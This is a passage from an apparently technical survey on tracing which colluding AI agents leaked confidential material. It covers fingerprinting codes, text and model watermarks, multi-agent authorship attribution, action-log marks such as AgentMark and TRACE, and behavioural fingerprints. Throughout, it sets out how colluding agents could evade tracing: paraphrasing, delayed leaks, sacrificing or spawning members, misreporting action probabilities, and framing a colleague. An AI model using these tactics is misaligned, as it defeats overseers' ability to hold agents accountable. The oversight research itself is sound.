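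As with a single leak, agents can remove the mark by paraphrasing the text. Encryption keys are safer because, as Fiat and Tassa note, combining two keys rarely produces a useful third. If colluders remove the mark from a fraction *q* of the leaks, the distributor can ignore those leaks and wait for others, but it needs 1/(1 − *q*) times as many rounds. Tracing would take ten times as long if paraphrasing worked nine times out of ten, and would be impossible if it always worked. The company would do better to mark something that the agents have to copy exactly, such as an access key.

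Colluders can also easily evade tracing by recording the material and releasing it later. Safavi-Naini and Wang point out that this makes Fiat and Tassa's scheme totally ineffective, because the distributor sees no leaks while it is sending the material and so never regroups anyone. They instead propose setting the marks for every segment in advance, so that the distributor can still interpret a late leak. One form of this scheme identifies up to *p* colluders within *p*² + *p* segments, or 110 for ten colluders, though it may need more marked versions of each segment.

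The dynamic Tardos scheme can also use codewords prepared in advance, and short delays lengthen its code only slightly. After removing a user, the distributor ignores the marks it had already sent out, because the removed user may have helped to leak them. With 25 colluders and a delay of eight marks, this adds 200 marks to the code.

But neither scheme can force a patient coalition to reveal all its members. If the agents wait until the company has released everything, they can publish only one member's copies and leave no evidence against the others. If the agents exist only for the length of a task, the company may have none left to cut off by the time a leak appears.

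Colluders can also replace the members they lose. Tassa notes that a pirate can activate another colluder partway through the tracing, and that one customer may have registered under several identities. Agents could do this by recruiting other agents, starting new copies of themselves or working under new identities. With a thousand agents, each new colluder can add about 11 rounds to Fiat and Tassa's scheme, so a coalition that gained a member every 11 rounds might never run out of members. The company could prevent this by denying new agents access to the marked material until the tracing was finished, but it would also have to stop existing agents from passing on their copies.

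The risk of being sacrificed may deter agents less than people. A television subscriber who takes the blame loses the service and may face prosecution, but an agent that cares only about the group's goal may lose nothing it values. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack risked their own tasks for the group. If the company gave every agent its own version, ten colluders could leak three times by sacrificing three members, and the company could identify the other seven only if the leaks continued.

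An overseer of agents may be able to produce further leaks by rerunning the agents, which a broadcaster can't do with its subscribers. If the company had saved each agent's state before the merger terms leaked, it could restart all thousand agents in a sealed environment with differently marked files, as often as it liked. Each run might expose a different scapegoat. But the restarted agents might make different choices from the originals or notice that the environment was artificial, so a leak in a rerun would be a reason to examine the original agent's transcript rather than proof that the original had colluded.

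## Watermarks that trace text and model copies to one of many users

Marks planted in a file survive only if the leaker copies the file's wording. If one of the merger company's agents describes the deal in its own words, the company needs a mark in those words, such as a text watermark. Whoever runs the model uses a secret key to influence its choice of words, and can later use the key to test whether a passage came from that model.

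### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. In one common kind of watermark, the software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes green tokens somewhat more likely. A reader sees ordinary text, but someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

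Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, applied such a watermark to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a quarter of the vocabulary green at each step. Under the right key, 62% of the tokens were green, and under any other key 25%. In a passage of 28 tokens, chance alone would produce 7 green tokens, give or take 2.3. The marked text would have about 17, which is roughly 4.5 times that margin above chance. With *n* tokens, the distance from chance in standard deviations is

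$$z \approx \frac{(0.62-0.25)\,n}{\sqrt{n\times 0.25\times 0.75}} \approx 0.85\sqrt{n}$$

Quadrupling the text therefore doubles the distance, and the risk of a false alarm falls much faster. Unmarked text has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of containing at least 17 green tokens out of 28, and less than a 1 in a trillion chance of containing at least 69 out of 112.

This calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence, but generated text repeats itself, as Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*. A repeated phrase can produce the same lists again, so the detector may count one coincidence several times and raise more false alarms than the formula predicts. Agents that post hundreds of messages from one template would probably make this worse.

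Identifying which agent wrote a passage takes more text than detecting that the passage is watermarked. Suppose the company gives each of its thousand agents a different key and tests all the keys on a 28-token passage. Each of the 999 innocent agents has a 1 in 15,000 chance of matching, so there is about a 6% chance that at least one does. With 268 million users, about 18,000 innocent ones would match. The more users there are, the stronger the evidence against any one of them has to be. In the GPT-2 test, detection was nearly certain by 28 tokens regardless of the number of users, but guessing the user correctly half the time took 16 tokens with 256 users and 61 tokens with 268 million. An accusation needs to be right much more often than that, which takes more text.

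Another kind of watermark leaves the model's overall probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model gives "rose" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "climbed" a probability of 0.4. The software uses the key to generate a number between 0 and 1, and writes "rose" if the number is below 0.6 and "climbed" if it isn't. Anyone without the key sees the usual 60:40 split, but the key holder can check that every choice matches the numbers the key generates.

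An innocent agent's key would reproduce the whole passage only by chance, with the same probability that the unmarked model would write it. GPT-2's tokens are unpredictable enough that each one typically makes this coincidence about 45 times less likely, so three tokens reduce its probability to about 1 in 90,000. For this kind of watermark, Li and colleagues proved that identifying one of *N* users takes about (ln *N*)/*h* tokens, where *h* measures how unpredictable each token is. Doubling the number of users therefore adds a fixed number of tokens to the text required. The proof covers unedited text from a single user, and inserting one word can defeat the tracing method it uses.

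Neither kind of watermark works where the model has no real choice of words. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, give the example of a model that recites the Gettysburg Address. Its answer can't carry a mark, because the same mark would appear in everybody's copy of the speech. For the same reason, a watermark can help the company trace a summary of the merger terms, but tracing two paragraphs copied word for word requires marks in the file.

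### Turning a yes-or-no mark into a codeword

Separate keys would be slow for a service like ChatGPT, which would have to test every passage against more than a hundred million of them. Cohen and colleagues instead give each user a codeword and spread its bits through the text. Their method can use any watermark that gives a yes-or-no answer and meets certain security conditions:

1. For a codeword of *L* bits, the provider creates 2*L* keys, one for a 0 and one for a 1 at each position.
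2. The model writes in blocks, each unpredictable enough for the yes-or-no watermark to register. For each block, the software picks a position at random and applies the key for the user's bit at that position.
3. To read a passage, the provider tries all 2*L* keys. If the "1" key for position 7 registers, bit 7 is a 1. If neither key for that position registers, the bit is missing.

Some bits will usually be missing even if nobody edits the text. Because the software picks positions at random, ten blocks will on average miss between three and four positions of a ten-bit codeword. The provider can wait for more text until every position has appeared, or it can use a code that tolerates missing bits, known as erasures. To recover all *L* bits with a failure probability of at most $e^{-\lambda}$, the proof requires

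$$k = L(\ln L + \lambda)$$

blocks. A ten-bit codeword needs 161 blocks for a one-in-a-million chance of failure. For long codewords, a code that can lose a fixed share of its bits needs a number of blocks roughly proportional to *L*, without the extra factor.

Tracing colluders requires codewords from a fingerprinting code. Unlike a marked document, this method can enforce the marking assumption, which is that colluders can't flip a bit they all share. If every colluder's codeword has a 1 at position 7, the software has never used the "0" key for that position on any of their text, so they can destroy the bit but can't change it to a 0 without the key.

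Colluders could still defeat the tracer if they could tell which key had marked each block. They could then publish only blocks that carry the same position in the codeword, so the tracer would recover only one bit. Cohen and colleagues therefore require an undetectable watermark, which means that no feasible test can distinguish marked from unmarked text without the key. Green lists don't meet this requirement. With a detectable watermark, the proof holds only if the colluders publish nearly everything the model wrote for them.

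### Users who learn from earlier outputs

Earlier proofs covered one output from one prompt, but real users read an answer and then ask for something else. Cohen and colleagues call these users adaptive, and show why they matter with a contrived scheme that doesn't watermark its output when the prompt already contains marked text. The scheme satisfies the older definition, but a user can get unmarked text by pasting one answer into the next prompt. Agents would do this routinely, because an agent's next prompt normally includes its own earlier output.

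The new definition lets a coalition *C* of up to *c* users ask the model as many questions as they like, choosing each one in light of earlier answers, and then publish a text. Let *S* be the set of users that the tracer names. If the text contains close enough versions of at least *k* blocks from the coalition's outputs, then, except with negligible probability,

$$S \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad S \subseteq C$$

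The tracer names at least one colluder and no innocent users. The colluders may reorder the blocks, drop some and add other text. The yes-or-no watermark determines how close a block must be to the original to count. Cohen and colleagues prove that an undetectable scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir withstands adaptive users. But in that scheme, a block counts only if it survives word for word.

The theorem gives the number of blocks but not their length, so the table assumes 100 words per block. It also assumes a one-in-a-million chance of missing too many bits. The rows for two colluders start from Tardos's original formula, with the same error rate for each innocent agent.

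| Codeword | Bits | Blocks needed | Words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ID for 1,024 agents, no collusion | 10 | 161 | 16,000 |
| Tardos's code, 2 colluders, no missing bits | 5,600 | 126,000 | 12.6 million |
| Hypothetical code twice as long that can lose half its bits | 11,200 | 8,300 | 830,000 |

Nuida's 420-bit code for three colluders among 300 users would also need about 8,300 blocks. The third row shows why Cohen and colleagues prefer codes that tolerate erasures. However, they warn that the best such code in theory has very large constants, and they did not work out exact lengths for a more practical one. A hundred words per block is also optimistic, because the formula for Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme implies blocks of at least 800 tokens, even for text as unpredictable as GPT-2's. The theorem shows that tracing colluders is possible, but only from text far longer than an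 ordinary leak.

The merger company could avoid most of this overhead by not using a fingerprinting code. With only a thousand agents, it can give each one its own key and test every key on every suspicious passage. If a block survives, the company can tell which agent wrote it from the key, and if a text combines blocks from ten agents, it can identify all ten. Cohen and colleagues reject separate keys because of the time and storage they would take with a huge number of users, but this matters much less with a thousand agents.

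It is harder to ensure that each key belongs to only one instance. If the provider assigns keys by account and all thousand agents call the model through one account, their texts will carry the same mark.

### Accuracy in experiments

Other researchers have fitted whole identities into a few hundred tokens, but they mostly offer experimental evidence, not proofs against collusion. *SAEMark* (2025) describes two earlier designs. Qu and colleagues cut the user's ID into segments, assign each token to a segment, and use the segment's value to choose the green list. Xu and colleagues use two paraphrasing models, one for 0 and one for 1, and rewrite each sentence with the model that matches the next bit.

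*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recovery rates. Each token carries evidence about several bits of the user's ID, and an error-correcting code repairs mistakes. The method recovered a 32-bit ID, enough for about four billion users, from 200 tokens in 89.8% of trials, compared with 20.8% for an earlier scheme called BiMark. With a 16-bit ID and 10% of the tokens replaced, the rates were 86.0% for WeaveMark and 30.7% for BiMark.

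Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, encode every bit of the ID at every token, giving more weight to bits that are still weak. They tested IDs of up to 64 bits and report better accuracy than eight other schemes, with the largest gains for long IDs. They also give a confidence score for each bit, which an investigator needs because a success rate of 89.8% doesn't show which answers are wrong.

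Long IDs can protect innocent agents even in a small group, because a misread ID is less likely to belong to another agent. If the merger company gives its thousand agents ten-bit IDs, nearly every misread ID will match another agent's. If it draws the IDs at random from all 32-bit strings, a random error will match another agent's ID only about once in 4.3 million times. Real errors often affect just a few bits, so the company should also choose IDs that differ in many places.

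*Pin It on Anyone* (2026) studies how an attacker without the key could forge an identity-carrying watermark to incriminate a specific user. Cohen and colleagues' theorem rules this out for their own construction, but it doesn't extend to other watermarks. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defends against forgery differently, by hiding digital signatures in the text. According to its review of earlier work, undetectable and unforgeable watermarks already existed but didn't survive editing. Its own signatures are designed to survive editing. The paper proves this guarantee mathematically but doesn't measure it on colluding users.

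### Paraphrase

Replacing a tenth of the tokens is a mild attack, since any language model can reword the whole passage. *HiMark* (2026) reports that its identity-carrying watermark is robust to paraphrase, but *StealthInk* (2025) acknowledges that its watermark still needs protection against sophisticated paraphrasing. It also cites the more basic difficulty that, for any marked text, there is always a high-quality unmarked text with the same meaning. A better watermark can make such a text harder to find but can't prevent someone from finding it.

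One response is to mark sentences instead of words. In *AliMark* (2026), the model drafts several versions of the next sentence and keeps one whose meaning, expressed as a list of numbers, matches the next part of a secret sequence of bits. Since a paraphrase may split or merge sentences, the detector tries several rearrangements of the suspect text and looks for the one that best matches the whole sequence. This makes the mark more robust, but the detector can tell only whether the text is marked, not who wrote it. A sentence can carry far fewer bits than its tokens can, so a short leak would have little room to encode a user's identity.

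Researchers have made progress on proving that watermarks survive smaller edits. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) notes that Cohen and colleagues had asked whether pseudorandom codes, the basis of several undetectable watermarks, withstand an adversary who can study earlier outputs, and that researchers have since built codes that do. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) aims for watermarks that survive a small number of edits even by someone who knows the secret key. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) describes the limits of earlier codes. One tolerates edits to a constant fraction of the text but requires much more unpredictable text, and another avoids that requirement but depends on a less standard mathematical conjecture. A full paraphrase can change most of the words, far more than a small number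 of edits.

The company has an advantage over a public service if its agents can use only the watermarked model, because an agent that paraphrases a leak then replaces the original author's mark with its own. The company would find the last agent to rewrite the text, but that agent could be innocent. A colluder might ask an unsuspecting colleague to tidy up some notes, then publish the result. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when colluders generated all of the text. An agent that can reach an unmarked model, such as one it has downloaded, can also have that model rewrite the text and leave no mark.

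### Tracing merged copies of a model

An overseer may also need to trace the model itself. The best-developed example comes from federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a central aggregator, which combines them and returns updated copies. If a stolen copy later appears as an online service, the group wants to know which participant leaked it.

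The aggregator can train each copy to give secret, distinctive answers to certain inputs, called triggers. An investigator can then send the triggers to the suspect service without seeing its weights. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) shows that two colluders can easily defeat ordinary triggers by averaging the weights of their copies. The merged model still does the main task well because both copies learned the same task. But the copies learned different answers to the triggers, and because neural networks aren't linear, averaging their weights doesn't average those answers or select one of them. The merged model often gives an answer that neither copy would have given, which violates the marking assumption and leaves the tracer with no useful evidence.

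BlackCATT uses a version of Tardos's code with more than two symbols. All participants' copies share the same 250 trigger images. For each image, the aggregator secretly assigns every participant one of the 10 or 100 labels that the model can output. The secret biases and the scoring work much as in the original code, except that the suspect model's outputs replace the leaked marks and the threshold for an accusation rises with the number of queries.

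The aggregator also simulates the attack while marking each copy. It averages the copy with up to five others, one at a time, and adjusts the copy so that each merged model gives one of the two participants' labels. It then alters the trigger images, which start as random noise, so that smaller differences between copies can produce the right labels. For one of the two network designs, it must also keep the copies' outputs similar on unrelated pictures, because otherwise the copies become too different to share updates.

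Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested coalitions among 20 participants on two standard image-classification tasks, using the networks VGG16 and ResNet18. The table shows how often the final set of triggers identified a colluder after the colluders averaged their copies, depending on when they stole them.

| Copies stolen after | VGG16, 2 colluders | VGG16, 5 colluders | ResNet18, 2 colluders | ResNet18, 5 colluders |
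|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 rounds | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| 500 rounds | 80% | 6% | 100% | 61% |
| 1,000 rounds | 100% | 19% | 100% | 89% |
| 1,500 rounds (end of training) | 100% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

The main weakness is theft before training ends. After 250 rounds, both networks were within about 1.5 percentage points of their final accuracy, so colluders could take a nearly finished model and usually escape. Keeping old triggers can help. With the triggers from round 250, the tracer caught 92% of pairs that had stolen ResNet18 at that point, but only 18% of groups of five. An investigator who doesn't know when the theft happened would have to try several sets of triggers, which makes a false match with an innocent participant more likely.

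The researchers set the permitted risk of a false accusation at one in a million. They saw no false accusations but ran far too few tests to confirm a rate that low, so they repeated the analysis with a limit of 10%. The tracer then accused the wrong participant in at most 4.2% of cases. When the suspect was an unrelated model that nobody had stolen, it accused someone in 8.4% of cases. Tardos's assumption that the triggers and labels are independent no longer strictly holds, because the aggregator adjusts the triggers after assigning the labels.

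BlackCATT works only on image classifiers so far, and a generative model would need an extra component to turn its output into labels, according to its paper. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) applies Tardos-style codes to language models that send each token to a few of their internal sub-networks, or "experts". Secret prompts make each licensee's copy choose a distinctive pattern of experts. The researchers identified single licensees with up to 100% accuracy when they could inspect the model, and at least 98.8% when they could see only its output probabilities. They also report that the marks resist colluders who average their weights, up to a coalition size that depends on the capacity of the code and the number of licensees. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) more simply plants many secret pairs of prompts and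 responses in each copy. It finds, in theory and in experiments, that a large number of pairs is crucial when hosts of different copies collude.

When colluders share text, they cut and paste, so each block keeps its author's mark and the marking assumption follows from the keys being secret. Colluders who merge models blend everything at once, so the aggregator has to train the copies to satisfy the assumption and measure how often they fail. A kind of merging that it didn't train against might break the assumption. BlackCATT mostly withstood one other kind of merging, in which colluders took whole layers from different copies. It also depends on a trusted aggregator that can see every copy, much as a text watermark depends on a trusted provider that holds the keys.

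Removing the mark damages a model more than a text. When colluders deleted more of a merged model's weights and retrained it, they became harder to trace, but the model became less accurate. A paraphrase, by contrast, can preserve everything a leaker wants to convey. But even a perfect trace would identify only the holder of a copy. A thousand agents running on the same weights would give the same answers to the triggers, so the company would have to run each agent on differently marked weights to tell them apart this way.

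## Marks and traits that separate agents in shared text and action logs

A watermark that identifies one author is less useful when several agents have written a document together. Suppose five of the merger company's agents each draft part of a briefing, a script joins the parts, and the company loses the logs. One part contains the confidential terms. To find out which agent wrote that part, the company has to work out from the finished document alone where each agent's text begins and ends.

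### Finding the authors of a joint document

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, present a method for this situation called Implicit Execution Tracing. Each agent has its own key, and the method works like this:

1. Before an agent writes a token, the software uses the agent's key and the preceding text to shuffle the vocabulary. It slightly raises the scores of tokens at some positions in the shuffled order and lowers others, and the model then draws a token as usual.
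2. To read a finished document, an investigator tries every agent's key on every token and scores how strongly that key would have favoured it. Wrong keys average about zero.
3. The software averages these scores over a window of 64 tokens, which it slides along the document 16 tokens at a time.
4. At each position, it subtracts the second-best agent's average from the best agent's. This margin tends to shrink where a window covers text by two authors. The software keeps a running total of how far the margin departs from its usual level, and places a boundary where the total is furthest from zero, provided it passes a threshold.
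5. It assigns each stretch between boundaries to the agent whose key fits best.

The method then records a hand-over from agent A to agent B wherever a stretch by A comes just before one by B. Nian and colleagues caution that these hand-overs reflect the order of the text, which may differ from the order in which the agents communicated. An agent that planned the leak but wrote none of the briefing would not appear.

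In the tests, all the agents ran on the same small Llama model, so they could not be told apart by their weights. Groups of four, five or six agents worked in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 conversations for each combination. The method assigned 94–96% of tokens to the right agent. ChatGPT and DeepSeek models, which had only the text, assigned 19–32% correctly, little better than guessing.

The true accuracy may be lower. Later experiments in the same paper, described as using the same pipeline, start from 86.3% for four agents in a chain and 82.9% for six. In the main comparison, a simple classifier that used word frequencies and no keys reached 80–84%. If the lower figures are closer to the true accuracy, the marks added little in this test, probably because the agents had different roles and so used different words. Copies doing the same job would be harder to tell apart by word frequency,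 but their keys would still differ.

Short contributions are harder to attribute. With a 16-token window, accuracy fell from 86% to about 81%, because each window contained too little evidence. With a 256-token window, it fell to between 64% and 77%, because windows often mixed several agents' text. A merger price is only a few tokens long, so an agent that inserted one into another agent's paragraph would probably escape notice.

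A stronger mark is easier to detect but interferes more with the model's choices. Nian and colleagues chose a moderate strength and report that it preserved quality on 100 arithmetic expressions and 100 school mathematics problems. Such problems show whether answers stay correct, but they are a weak test of prose quality.

The marks survived some rewriting. Translating the text into French and back reduced accuracy by 2.4%, and going through Chinese reduced it by 5.3%. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text reduced it by 5.6%. But the software was given the true boundaries in these tests, and nobody was trying to remove the marks.

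The method can misattribute unmarked text because it assigns every stretch to whichever agent scores highest. If a person or an unregistered agent wrote the confidential part, the method would still attribute it to one of the company's agents. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) considers documents that mix unmarked text with text made under several keys. An investigator can require the best score to pass a threshold, but the threshold has to rise with the number of keys. When Nian and colleagues added eight unused keys to a group of four, accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. That is encouraging for small groups, but they didn't test a thousand keys on text that none of the agents wrote.

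If two agents share a key, the company can only narrow the author down to the pair, and an agent that obtains another's key can write passages in the other's name. A rewritten passage carries the rewriter's mark, as with other text watermarks, but a passage copied word for word keeps its original author's, which can mislead an investigator. A colluder could frame a colleague without stealing any key by surrounding one leaked sentence with a hundred words copied from the colleague's earlier work. An investigator checking 64-token windows would probably attribute the whole passage to the colleague.

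### Why action logs lose the marks

Much of what agents do is logged without any prose. An agent might write that it will save its summary to the shared drive so that the lawyers can find it, but the log may record only an upload command, a file name and a folder. *Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that describes bookmarking a travel post with a certain tag. The platform receives only a "bookmark" and a "tag", so most of the words that could have carried a mark are lost.

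The remaining words often can't carry a mark, because a tool may accept only one spelling of a command, and changing a token can make the call fail. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an investigator may see only an agent's external actions, not the tokens or reasoning behind them. Researchers have therefore put the mark in the choice of action.

An agent takes far fewer actions than it generates tokens. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.4 usable choices per task in ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call real online services, and 23 to 25 steps per task in ALFWorld, where agents do household tasks in a text-based world. Many of those choices have one clearly best answer, and pushing the agent towards another could make it fail.

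### Hiding an identity in a choice of actions

Agent Guide applies the green-list idea to actions. The model gives a probability for each action on a fixed list, and the software uses a key and the round number to pick some actions to favour and raises their probabilities. The detector counts how often the agent chose a favoured action.

Suppose an agent needs to check a figure and has four equally good ways to do it: search the contract, query a database, search the web or ask a colleague. Each has a probability of 25%. The key favours two of them and multiplies their probabilities by 1.5. After rescaling to a total of 100%, each favoured action has a probability of 30%, so the agent picks one of the pair 60% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 such choices, an unmarked agent would pick a favoured action 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A marked agent would pick one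 about 60 times, which is two standard deviations above chance. A gap of four standard deviations takes 400 choices.

The bias can do harm only when some of the four actions are better than others. When Gao and colleagues tested a similar biased mark on ALFWorld, the agents' success rate fell from 82.4% to 74.3%.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, avoid the bias and encode an identity at the same time. In the example, the software numbers the four actions from 0 to 3, so each choice can carry two bits. The key and the current context produce a secret shift, also from 0 to 3. The software adds the shift to the next two bits of the agent's identity, subtracts 4 if the result is above 3, and takes the action with that number. If the identity begins 10 11 01, the first three choices might look like this:

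| Step | Identity bits | As a number | Secret shift | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 (query the database) |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 (search the contract) |
| 3 | 01 | 1 | 2 | 3 (ask a colleague) |

An investigator with the key recalculates the shifts and subtracts them to recover 2, 3 and 1. The shifts look random to anyone else, so each action still appears a quarter of the time on average, whatever the identity.

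Five such choices carry ten bits, enough to number a thousand agents. Longer identities protect innocent agents better, as they do in text watermarks. If each agent has a random 30-bit identity, which takes fifteen choices to encode, an unmarked log has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching any of the thousand agents.

When the actions aren't equally likely, AgentMark divides the probabilities into layers. For actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it chooses evenly among all three 60% of the time, chooses evenly between the two most likely 20% of the time, and takes the most likely action the other 20%. These layers add up to the original probabilities. The last layer carries no information because it contains only one action, and the three together carry about 1.1 bits on average.

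Gao and colleagues measured 1.68 bits per ToolBench task with AgentMark and about 50 bits per ALFWorld task. At those rates, a 30-bit identity would take about 18 ToolBench tasks but less than one typical ALFWorld task. AgentMark did not reduce the agents' success rate in their tests.

### Missing, inserted and altered steps

AgentMark makes each embedded bit a check on several identity bits, so the identity can still be recovered when some steps are missing from the log. In a simplified example with a three-bit identity, four steps might record the first bit, the second bit, the third bit, and whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Any three of these are enough to work out the identity. The real system chooses the checks pseudorandomly and solves the resulting equations. With a 30-bit identity and any 40 surviving bits, the chance that the equations have no unique solution is less than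 1 in 1,000.

This works well for missing steps. An inserted or altered step does more damage because it can add a false equation. The investigator also needs the list of probabilities and enough of the original context to recalculate each shift. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) leaves open how reliable recovery is when an agent's running context changes.

*TRACE*, by Gao and colleagues, deals with an intermediary that controls the log and wants to remove the mark. Their example is a reseller that licenses a developer's agent and sells it under another name. The reseller stores the records of tool calls and results for billing, so it can edit them before an investigator sees them. A coordinating agent that collects its workers' logs could edit them in much the same way.

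If a mark's key depends on each step's position, the reseller can defeat it by deleting one record, which shifts every later step. Rewriting the records' contents without deleting any defeats a mark whose key depends on those contents, because the detector then gets the wrong input. TRACE therefore puts two separate marks in each log.

One mark is in the choice of action. The software uses a key and the previous step's recorded actions to generate a number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each available action. If the agent would normally take an action with probability $p$, the software picks the action with the largest value of

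$$r^{1/p}$$

When all four actions have the same probability, the one with the largest number wins. When they differ, the formula favours likely actions by just enough that each wins with its original probability. The detector recalculates the numbers and adds up −ln(1 − *r*) for the actions in the log. An unmarked choice scores 1 on average. With four equal actions, a marked choice averages

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\approx 2.08$$

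After 25 such choices, a typical marked log scores 52 and a typical unmarked log scores 25. An unmarked log would score 52 or more about one time in 90,000, roughly the error rate the merger company needs to check a thousand agents. TRACE only tests whether a particular developer's agent produced a log, so the company would have to give each agent its own keys.

If someone deletes a record, only the next step's key changes, and the detector has the correct keys again after that. By the same reasoning, inserting a false entry would affect detection only at that entry and the next step.

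The other mark is the number of records that follow each decision. The key and the decision's position determine whether the log should contain one record or two. When it should contain two, the software adds a harmless record that repeats information the agent already has. An unmarked log matches this pattern at about half of its decisions, so its chance of matching at 30 out of 30 is one in a billion. Rewording the records doesn't affect this mark, but deleting the extra records or inserting new ones damages it. Inserting a false decision would also shift the positions of all the later ones. Gao and colleagues rely on comparing the log with the developer's own record of execution to expose such changes.

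### How well TRACE survives a hostile log-holder

With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, TRACE had no clear effect on the success rate. The rate on familiar ALFWorld tasks was 83.6% with the mark and 82.4% without it, and on ToolBench it was 76.6% with the mark and 77.2% without it. The extra records lengthened the logs by 11 or 12 entries per ALFWorld task.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the action mark identified 87–94% of single ALFWorld logs as coming from the marked agent, and the record-count mark identified 85–86%. A single ToolBench log was too short, but the record-count mark succeeded every time when ten were combined. A 1% rate may suit a dispute between one developer and one reseller, but it would produce about ten false matches among a thousand agents with separate keys.

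The next table shows the marks' detection scores on ToolBench. Each score pools more than a hundred logs and is roughly the number of standard deviations above chance. Gao and colleagues count any score above 2 as a detection.

| Attack | TRACE, choice of action | TRACE, number of records | AgentMark | Biased mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 7.1 |
| 70% of observation records deleted | 4.1 | Below 2 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
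| Strongest rewriting | −3.5 | 14.3 | −4.0 | 0.3 |

In the rewriting attack, a language model replaced recorded actions with others that a sensible agent might have taken. The score for the action mark fell below zero because every replacement was an action that had not been selected originally, and so tended to have a low number. AgentMark did better than either of TRACE's marks when records went missing, but only the record-count mark survived rewriting. When the attacker both removed records and rewrote steps, TRACE failed with 70% of the records missing and at least 60% of the steps rewritten. It also narrowly failed with half the records missing and 80% of the steps rewritten.

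These results depend on the reseller being unable to change the actions the agent really took or edit the source from which the investigator gets the list of available actions. If a reseller runs the task again on a different model, the new log will have no mark. The investigator may detect the substitution from the missing mark but can't use it to identify the other model.

Gao and colleagues assume that the agent itself cooperates. Both AgentMark and TRACE rely on the agent to report how likely it is to take each action, so a colluder could claim to be 100% certain every time. The software would then have only one action to choose from and could not leave a mark in the actions, although TRACE could still vary the number of records. A colluder could also write one script that carries out fifty operations, so that the log contains only one choice. An overseer might notice either habit, but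 this would only give grounds for suspicion and would not identify the agent.

Action marks can also cause the wrong agent to be blamed. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which severe damage to a log removed the evidence, and reusing a session let forged logs pass as the owner's. The paper recommends judging a mark partly by what observers can learn from marked logs, since that may help them forge it.

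According to *LoRo-Mark* (2026), AgentWM steers each user's copy of an agent towards its own subset of equivalent tool sequences, and ActHook adds decoy actions that a secret trigger activates. ActHook is less relevant to identifying which agent acted because it protects recorded logs against use as training data.

### Traits that identify a model

An overseer who planted no marks can still look for behavioural fingerprints. These work on agents that the overseer doesn't control, and they have no key to steal. But the overseer can't choose how distinctive the fingerprints are or which agents share them.

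A model's writing style can be very distinctive. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had one AI agent hold ordinary conversations with others built on six models. A classifier that used word and character patterns, punctuation and message length identified the right model 98% of the time from a few turns. It also distinguished two sizes of the same OpenAI model with 95% accuracy.

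Removing names doesn't hide a model's writing style. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, studied a system in which several models analyse political statements anonymously. A small trained classifier assigned each text to one of four model families or to "unknown". When tested with statements it had not seen before, it scored 0.978 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications. One giveaway was GPT-5.2's frequent use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

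White and colleagues also tried to link conversations that shared a hidden system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives an agent. They trained a model on pairs of conversations with 15 prompts, then tested it on five new prompts. Both conversations in a pair came from the same underlying model, so only the prompt could differ. The trained model reached an AUC of 0.768, meaning it scored a matching pair higher than a non-matching pair 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50 conversations from each agent, the AUC rose to 0.943.

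Even a score of 0.943 is too low to pick one agent from a large group. At that level, the method found 76% of true matches and wrongly linked 7.3% of non-matching agents. If the merger company's thousand agents all had different prompts, the method would link a suspect's conversations to about 73 innocent agents.

The links held up outside the laboratory. On five airlines' customer-service assistants, with names and flight details disguised, the AUC was 0.867 for single pairs of text segments and 0.927 when the researchers combined 50. On conversations with suspected scammers, it was 0.81 after they removed repeated messages that had inflated it to 0.96. When another model paraphrased every reply, the AUC fell by 0.10, but using ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94. The method may therefore depend more on what an agent says than on its exact words.

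Models also differ in how they work. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents check their edits, how they recover from a temporary failure, and what they do when the specification contradicts the tests. They identified the right model out of 24 from its sequence of actions with 91–99% accuracy, depending on the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). They needed separate reference data for each harness, because the same model can behave differently in another one. When the test also included models missing from the reference data, they distinguished known models from unknown ones with about 80% accuracy.

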